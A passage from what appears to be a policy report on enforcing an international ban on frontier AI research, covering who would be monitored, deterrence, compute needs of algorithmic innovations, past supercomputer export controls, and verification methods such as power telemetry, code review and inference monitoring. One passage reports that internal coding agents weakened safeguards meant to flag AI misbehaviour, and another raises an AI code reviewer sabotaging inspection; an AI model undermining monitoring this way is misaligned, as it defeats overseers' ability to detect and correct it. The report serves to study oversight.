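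All this is practical only if the list is short. In 2025 David Luan, who ran an Amazon laboratory working on general AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people ("sub-150") with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, then raised the figure to about 5,000 technical staff to allow for companies that don't publish names. Their estimates rise quickly as the group widens.

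The table shows how many interviewers it would take to interview everyone in each group twice a year, if each interviewer does one interview a day and works 220 days a year.

| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to lead frontier work | 150 | 2 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 45 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 640 |
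| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 9,100 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | 91,000 |

Covering the top companies would take about as many interviewers as a small police station has officers. Covering the conference-goers would take a full-scale agency, and no inspectorate that a free country would accept could cover the last group. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

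A short list of people to monitor could still contain the wrong ones. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, including an intern whom no agency would have thought to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of machine intelligence without being noticed. They expect a determined intelligence service to spot large efforts, which need many researchers and chips.

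Governments could also pay researchers to stop doing forbidden work. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others opened the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, a small fraction of what the leading companies spend on data centres. This might be the cheapest part of a ban, though voters might object to paying for it.

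### How many people would stop

A ban doesn't need to catch everyone if most people obey it. *Why a research ban?* guesses that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The number isn't based on a study. The remaining 0.1% would be 5 people if the group is the staff at top AI companies, but about 10,000 if it is everyone with basic AI knowledge. The people who carry on also wouldn't be a random sample. The same page says that some in the industry proudly declare that humanity should die to AIs, and a prison sentence may not deter them.

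Scher is less optimistic and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The size of the drop depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban. Much of it would come from lost funding rather than fear of punishment, since investors would not put billions into a business whose product is illegal.

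Even at the worse end of this range, with hundreds of people ignoring the research ban, the treaty's compute threshold would last much longer than it would without a ban. At the rate that Scher and colleagues use, five years of unrestricted research would weaken the threshold by a factor of 243. At a tenth of that pace, the factor would be only about 1.7. Progress would probably fall by less than effort does, because many of the people who stop would have been duplicating each other's work. If progress falls only with the square root of effort, 10% of the effort produces about 32% of the progress, and five years would weaken the threshold by a factor of roughly 6. This calculation assumes that the people who ignore the ban get no extra help from AI, which is doubtful.

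John Villasenor doubts that a government could enforce even a much narrower ban. In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, he predicted that the American government would not raid companies, and he said it lacked the people and technology to check them. It would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, he wrote, and nobody had a list of whom to ask. Without a whistleblower, he thought violations would be "nearly impossible to detect".

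This is a good objection to a hurried moratorium that no agency is ready to enforce. It is weaker against the biggest companies, because their names are well known and a project with hundreds of staff has hundreds of possible whistleblowers, so Villasenor's exception covers a lot. Self-reporting can also work fairly well when a false report is a crime and somebody checks a sample, as with income tax. But tax authorities also get independent reports from employers and banks. A research agency would have no second source on a researcher at home or a small, unknown start-up, so Villasenor seems to be right about those cases.

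Deterrence would be least effective against secret state projects. A scientist who works for one is obeying the government and probably has more to fear from refusing. The government itself might fear how other countries would react if they found out, but finding out would again depend on intelligence services.

### When AI does the research

Most of these methods rely on people who know about the work, and AI companies now need fewer people for each piece of it. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the most detailed figures. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may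 reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The median researcher in a survey would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

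If a company made that trade, cutting a project from 470 people to 282 would lower the chance of a report within a year only from 99% to 94%, assuming as before that each insider has a 1% chance of reporting. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggests that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If the project needed only a tenth of its original staff, or 47 people, the chance would fall to 38%. For a team of five with enough chips, the chance is already only about 5%, so it would change little.

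Colleagues who remain may also know less about each other's work. In September OpenAI said that fewer people were attending the office hours where teams help researchers with failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Fewer researchers were also posting questions in a main support channel. Anthropic quoted an employee who misses the "gift economy of small favors" in which people asked each other for help with scripts. Someone who helped a colleague fix a strange experiment would have known that it existed, and might have remembered it if an inspector asked.

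But the agents' logs give inspectors far more text to search, and they can search it by subject. For its September report, OpenAI used software to sort its agents' work by type of research activity and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Inspectors could use similar software, along with automated code review, to look for restricted research.

AI agents have begun to contribute research ideas, and their logs can show when they did. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report still credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

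A log is useful only if the company keeps it and nobody tampers with it, so a record-keeping law would need to specify how long companies must store agents' sessions. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Rewards and immunity would not give an agent a reason to testify.

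More logs and fewer witnesses would affect the three kinds of violator differently. A known company would become easier to inspect, as long as it had to preserve its records and inspectors could read them. A secret state project would gain, because it could keep all the logs on its own machines and let in fewer people who might defect. An isolated researcher with a capable model on a private computer would also gain, because they could do the work of a small team without recruiting one. Scher notes that most AI research currently takes both human experts and computing power, but that once AI can do the experts' part, only the computing power is necessary. A list of 5,000 names would then be much less useful.

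### Privacy and political abuse

Scher concedes that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower schemes carry the least risk, because they don't require watching people who aren't suspected of anything. Interviews, monitored computers and controlled offices without personal phones affect everyone on the list, nearly all of whom will have done nothing wrong.

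The list in Article IX includes people who used to work on restricted subjects, and the article sets no date for removing them. An engineer who left an AI company in 2026 to teach mathematics could still have to explain their career to inspectors in 2046. The list also includes people in "adjacent areas", a phrase that could cover much of statistics and computer science. A government that wanted to harass a critical professor could declare the professor's field adjacent, then ask for interviews, files and the names of students. Official oversight of interviews is supposed to protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but it would do little to protect them from their own government.

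Paperwork rules can do harm in democracies too. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative soon afterwards, following complaints that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. A research ban would require many more forms, and a large share of the people filling them in would be immigrants.

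## How much computing AI research needs, and how that changes

Governments could avoid most of this surveillance if controlling chips were enough to stop the research. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, so a strict enough limit on hardware would also limit research. Whether such a limit could work depends on how much computing it takes to develop a useful idea.

### Thirty-six innovations

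The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best openly available models when released, and their developers had described the training in detail.

For each innovation, Barnett took two measures of the computing used in the paper that introduced it. The first was the total number of operations used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. The second was hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

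The table lists seven of the 36. The last column converts each total into the time eight H100s would need at 40% of full speed, a realistic rate for training.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into common fragments) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
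| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss (spreads work evenly within a model) | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 10 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (divide compute between model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| DeepSeekMoE (uses only part of the model at a time) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

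Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation so that it runs faster or spreads over more chips, while giving mathematically the same answer. Researchers don't have to train a whole model to check such an idea, because they know the result won't change. But they may need a lot of chips for a short time. ZeRO, a 2019 method for dividing training memory among many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware would have affected it even though a limit on total operations would not.

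Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half could have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

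The result for eight H100s is less well supported than the other result. Only 23 of the 36 entries include a figure for hardware, and nine of the 13 without one took more than 6 × 10²² operations, which suggests they used large clusters. But people with few chips can run them for longer, and in a year eight H100s could perform the operations behind 29 of the 36 innovations. Some of those methods, however, exist to coordinate many chips and need many chips to test.

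The study counts only the computing that researchers reported for their successes. This leaves out failed experiments, which may have used a lot more, and later work that confirmed an innovation at larger scale. Because the study relies on open models, it misses whatever Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. It also excludes post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant and teaches it to reason. These omissions mostly make the study underestimate how much computing the research used. But the researchers also had little reason to save computing. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

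### What eight chips can do

At 40% of full speed, eight H100s perform

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At that rate, 10²¹ FLOP takes under four days and 10²² about 36 days. Reaching 10²⁴, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, takes about ten years. Training a frontier model in 2025 took 10 to 100 times that much computing, which would take the same eight chips 100 to 1,000 years.

People already do research at the smaller end of this range in public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Contributions from AI agents have begun to appear among the records, and a project listed in METR's *Notes* separated them from those of humans. Success in such a contest doesn't necessarily carry over to frontier models. METR (2026) thinks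 agents may do well on "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that companies have already optimised heavily.

A small cluster is enough to try out many ideas but not to build a frontier model. A hardware cap would keep an isolated researcher from training a dangerous model, at least at first, but the researcher could still find a better method and send it to somebody with more chips.

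### Ideas that pay off at scale

Small experiments may achieve less than Barnett's count suggests, because it doesn't account for how useful each innovation is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

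The gains increased with model size. In a second set of experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times to 29 times when the team set a more demanding target for accuracy. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

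Under a cap of eight chips, researchers could still have invented the transformer, which took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop and already worked well at that size. They would not have learned how much it would eventually matter. The Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ operations, and it replaced a 2020 rule that was wrong partly because it came from small models. Under the cap, researchers would probably have kept the wrong rule for longer.

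Davidson uses made-up numbers to illustrate how a method's benefit can depend on the scale of training. The example method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson's guess that this scale dependence would slow progress only a little applies to companies that keep their largest clusters but stop adding to them. A treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would shrink the largest training runs to between a tenth and a hundredth of their 2025 size, so some methods would lose part of the benefit they already provide.

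The computing used to develop new ideas has also been growing. Excluding innovations that took negligible operations, Barnett found that the number of operations rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, because the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. All eight innovations from 2024 took at least 10²¹ operations, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress.

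It's hard to tell whether the newer ideas needed so much computing or whether researchers used it because they had it. If discoveries that take little computing are running out, a cap on computing becomes more effective every year, but if well-funded companies have just become less efficient, a cap would mainly push them to use less computing for the same research.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

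AI agents make this uncertainty more important, because they could give a company far more research labour without a matching increase in the chips it uses for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well labour can replace computing. If σ is well above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments better, but if it is near 0, additional researchers add little because they have to wait for the same machines.

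Suppose a company's chips stay fixed while AI gives it 100 times as much research labour. If labour and computing have equal weight in the model, the company's effective research effort becomes

(½ + ½ × 100ᵃ)¹ᐟᵃ, where a = (σ − 1)/σ

times what it was before. With σ = 2.58, effort rises about 35-fold. As σ approaches 0, it doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu found support for both answers in the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ = 2.58 with a model based on raw computing, and σ = −0.10 with one based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive. The data aren't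 enough to determine which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the estimates assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training.

Newer evidence counts against the extreme form of the bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, a comment on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) notes that additional labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without computing becoming a bottleneck. Davidson still finds it plausible that it will become one later. Anthropic also has a very large number of chips, and the same researchers would presumably reach a limit much sooner with only 16 chips.

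Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modeled whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in chips or staff in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For that to happen in their model, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, though they think it has been rising. By these estimates, progress would gradually slow if chips and staff stopped growing, but a government couldn't count on that remaining true.

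### How fast a threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln r

Suppose a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today is just dangerous enough to prohibit. Once better methods have cut the requirement to 10²² FLOP, eight H100s can train it in 36 days. That hundredfold reduction takes about 4.2 years if methods improve threefold each year, or 1.1 years if they improve 60-fold each year, the top of Barnett's range.

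Several estimates of past progress fall near the slow end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute requirement halved every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and in another paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and Han measured gains from newer data and newer recipes that would multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

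| Improvement per year | Basis | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Small models, data and recipes combined | 7.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | Matching GPT-2 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | Typical historical estimate | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's current best guess | 2 years |
| 60-fold | Top of Barnett's range | 1.1 years |

The two slowest rates come from small models, where the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest progress should be slower. These rates may be the better guide to progress under a strict cap, which would leave researchers with only small models. But when a treaty took effect, all the methods that companies had already developed on large clusters would still exist, including any they had not yet published.

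Most of these figures also describe the years before 2026. The sharp break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining results came in February 2026, so the historical rates may be out of date. Larger training runs may explain part of the break, so it doesn't give a new value of r.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a less dramatic explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while also moving to larger runs. The post treats this as the default explanation, without claiming it is definitely true. If it's right, the new pace may not last, and a threshold can seem stable for two years and then lose much of its value within months.

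Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement in AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

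*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, presents Anthropic's own pretraining curve and explains the drawbacks of basing a limit on such a curve. The curve doesn't measure reinforcement learning at all. Two of Anthropic's concerns, as Lorica summarises them, are that companies under a pretraining limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A threshold that counts all training compute would address the first concern but not the second.

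### How long a halt could last

*The Closing Window* describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, since a method can't be withdrawn once many people know it. Barnett rates a failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse, and successful tampering with chip monitoring as reversible. These ratings are judgements. Barnett also assumes that training will remain far more demanding than running a finished model, but acknowledges that this may change.

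Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips and preparing for restrictions now, while this is relatively cheap, but doesn't give a date by which they must act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a model that could automate dangerous research, so governments that wait may discover a point of no return only after passing it.

A halt can weaken even if everyone obeys the research ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capabilities research, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, because it would have more computing power by then.

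The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. If the time is w months and monitoring would expose a cheater at a rate of m findings per month, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. With Gan's payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once mw reaches 0.383, or a 32% chance of discovery. That is enough because a country that gets caught ends up back in a race, which it likes less than the pause. But above 0.0556 findings a month, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The shortest workable warning time is therefore 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months, and the agreement reaches that point in month 18.9.

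The 18.9-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took some inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, including the value each country places on survival and control, for which there is no evidence. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. Yet with the same numbers, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced stage first, so the deadline matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. Growth in computing power shortens the warning time, so a treaty that also restricted chip production should last longer.

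The result depends heavily on the price of monitoring. Halving that price would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

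## Checking what computers are used for

The United States has tried before to control what other countries compute. Starting in the 1980s, it sold supercomputers to countries it didn't fully trust, on condition that the buyers not use the machines to design weapons. The written conditions were about as strict as anything in the AI treaty drafts, but by 1998 hardly anyone was checking whether buyers met them.

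### Supercomputers sold with conditions

In 1987 India wanted to buy a Cray XMP-24, an American supercomputer with two processors. The US government considered it too powerful for a country with close ties to the Soviet Union and offered the single-processor XMP-14 instead. India accepted that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine cost $20 million, and the Indian government said the machine was for research on monsoons and agriculture.

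India's stated purpose, simulating weather, was plausible but hard to verify. Programs that simulate weather and programs that simulate an exploding bomb both calculate how fluids move, so the same computer suits both. Selling India a weaker machine at least limited what it could compute, whatever program it ran.

The United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer exports since 1984. In June 1991 they agreed on tighter rules for computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists the conditions for sales to countries that raised security concerns. They included constant monitoring by security staff, inspection of programs, audits of the computer's activities, and limits on who could use it and what kinds of programs they could run. The two governments would also consult before each such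 sale, which made it harder for a buyer to get looser terms by switching suppliers.

*Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out a later standard version. The buyer promised to use the computer only for approved activities, which could not include work on nuclear explosives or on missiles that could carry them. The buyer's security staff had to arrange round-the-clock monitoring, inspect programs when necessary, and remove any that broke the terms of the licence. The buyer had to keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials could visit at short notice to analyse the programs, read the logs and check who was using the machine.

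These rules covered the program as well as the machine, which is necessary for finding a forbidden calculation. But the people watching the computer every day worked for the buyer, and most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

The plan restricted "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. People who only entered data into an approved program, as a bank's customers do, didn't count as having this access. That distinction would be hard to keep today, because someone who enters a request into an approved coding agent can get a new program written and run.

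### How the conditions wore away

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the thresholds. Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could now import computers that performed up to 7,000 million operations per second without a licence. The number of export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

A higher threshold could end the safeguards on a machine even if the reason for them remained. In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against selling Israel's defence ministry a Cray computer rated at 2,625 million operations per second, because it was going to a secret site where Americans couldn't verify its use. Under the new threshold, the Cray no longer counted as a supercomputer and needed no safeguard plan, so officials approved the sale even though the site was still secret, according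 to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

The new rules still required a licence for sales to weapons laboratories, but sellers had to work out for themselves who their buyers were. Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

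The administration relied on a Stanford University study that described computers performing up to 4,000 or 5,000 million operations per second as already "uncontrollable". GAO objected that the study gave no empirical evidence for this claim, and found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy comparable machines elsewhere without restrictions. Still, ordinary computers were catching up. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 million operations per second, more than twice the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

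Officials also did little to check how buyers used the computers that remained under export controls. Their visits confirmed where a computer was but not what it was doing. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide this, and that the visiting officials weren't trained to notice. Experts could find out by examining the computer's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. The Commerce Department no longer reviewed usage logs, had made no short-notice visits, and considered monitoring ultimately the job of exporters, who presumably had little wish to investigate their own customers.

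Inspectors rarely looked for forbidden programs, so this history is weak evidence about whether they can catch one. It more strongly suggests that governments stop looking once computers get cheaper and companies want to sell them. Cheaper hardware would put the same pressure on a compute threshold for AI, and better training methods would add to it.

### The modern equivalents

An inspectorate for AI could use four kinds of check on computers it knows about.

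| Check | What inspectors observe | What they infer | What stays hidden | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference | Power, memory use, temperature | Whether a chip is training a model | The method and its purpose | Tests on single chips and small groups of chips |
| Reviewing training code | The program for a training run | Whether it contains a new method | Who found the method, and how | Proposal |
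| Monitoring inference | Requests to AI models, and their output | Whether someone is using a model for restricted research | The user's purpose, and work done without AI | Companies do this for other forbidden uses |
| Approving models | Which model a chip is running | That the model can't do restricted research | Abilities that the tests missed | Tests of ways to identify a model; the lists are a proposal |

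Verification under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from inference. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant checks to build into them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes ways for such hardware to verify what a chip is doing without showing inspectors the customer's code or data.

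### Telling training from inference

A chip runs a finished model by passing data through it in one direction. To train a model, the chip must also work backwards through it to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. The chip then updates the parameters, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory and causes a brief dip in power. In a large cluster, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the power used by the whole building rises and falls about once a second.

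Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. It did less well on some kinds of deliberately disguised work. The readings come from software that the chip's owner controls, so inspectors could rely on them only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering.

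An inspector can measure a chip's electric current from outside instead of trusting the owner's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

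Inspectors can also look for any work that differs from what the operator declared, without knowing in advance what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew while doing its declared work and built a monitor that raised an alarm when the current no longer resembled those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a small model, and the method depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work.

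A power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they used simulated data, and the meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

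Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when inspectors monitor many chips. If they used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 100,000 chips that were all doing permitted work, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 an hour, although that rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little data for a reliable estimate. Inspectors could look only for large groups of chips that seem to be training at the same time, because a large training run uses many chips at once. That would work for enforcing a compute threshold, but it would miss small experiments.

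A more basic problem for a research ban is that these tests don't detect research. A university can train a small model for a permitted purpose, and a company can test a faster way of running a chatbot without training anything. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce this way than a simple ban on training.

Training and inference are also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

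### Reviewing training code for new methods

Suppose a researcher develops the passage-skipping trick after a ban takes effect, and nobody sees the whiteboard or the first test on eight chips. To use the trick in a large training run, someone would still have to put it into the program that runs on a large cluster, and under the treaty inspectors would already be monitoring almost all such clusters. A reviewer would only need to know that the trick wasn't in use when the ban began, not who had the idea.

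Scher proposes this kind of review for training on monitored clusters, either for every run or for those above a certain size. Operators would submit all their code, and reviewers would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. An AI system could review most of the code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a problem, which would protect trade secrets.

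Code review matters most for a research ban because it can find a new method after the research is done. The other checks only work while an experiment is running or when someone makes a request. A new method stays in the program for as long as people use it, so every large run gives inspectors another chance to find it. Researchers who know this also have less reason to develop such a method, since it would be hard to use where it is most valuable.

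*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar check on finished models. Any model in large-scale use would need a declared training history. If someone trained a model on an undeclared cluster and then tried to run it for millions of customers on a monitored one, inspectors could ask where it came from.

Reviewers would need a record of what people knew on the day the ban began. Published papers would supply part of it, but the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. Companies would have to deposit those methods with the authorities in advance, or a reviewer could mistake an old secret for a new discovery. The resulting archive would be extremely valuable to spies, and it would contain the knowledge that the treaty is meant to keep from spreading.

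Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as new. Most methods modify earlier ones, and engineers often rewrite programs to make them faster. FlashAttention, which only rearranges a calculation, could count as either a new method or better programming. But an engineer could often clear up a false alarm quickly by pointing to an older paper or an entry in the archive, while explaining a strange pattern of electricity use would take much more work.

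The code review is useless if the cluster runs a different program from the one inspectors read. Inspectors could check this by repeating part of the run on their own computers and comparing the results, but researchers have so far demonstrated exact repetition mainly for inference. The code also doesn't show how someone improved the training data. Scher proposes reviewing the data separately, and says methods for verifying which data went into a model need more research.

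For now, code review is only a proposal, and its error rates are unknown. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be trained to look for restricted research. Inspectors would have to make sure that operators ran the review every time and that nobody had fooled the AI reviewer. The reviewer also must not be trying to sabotage the process.

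The review would become less useful if better methods let developers train powerful models outside the monitored clusters, where inspectors would never see their code.

### Monitoring what people ask AI to do

AI companies already use classifiers to look for forbidden requests, such as requests for help with weapons. To detect AI research, a classifier would check users' requests, the model's answers and the model's use of tools such as code editors. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to what the classifiers look for, but difficult to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything.

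This kind of monitoring comes closest to observing thought, because a researcher may explain an idea to an AI model before testing it. If someone asks an agent to find a way to estimate, with less compute, which passages a language model can skip, a classifier could flag the request before any experiment runs. But the request, like the code, might not show whether the method was for a frontier model or for translation software.

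The volume of requests also makes checking harder. If a company handles a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 100,000 false alarms a day. Reading those conversations would invade the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, including users who discuss their health or business plans with the same model that others use for research.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen are based on technology in commercial use today. The ratings measure whether the technology is available, not how well it would enforce a treaty. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that operates the system itself and is determined to cheat. This kind of monitoring would therefore work better on a company's customers than on a government with its own data centre.

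### Allowing only approved models

A stricter alternative would be to let AI chips run only models that can't do restricted research. Inspectors would test each model, put the safe ones on a list, and check that the chips ran nothing else. They would then have less reason to read what people wrote.

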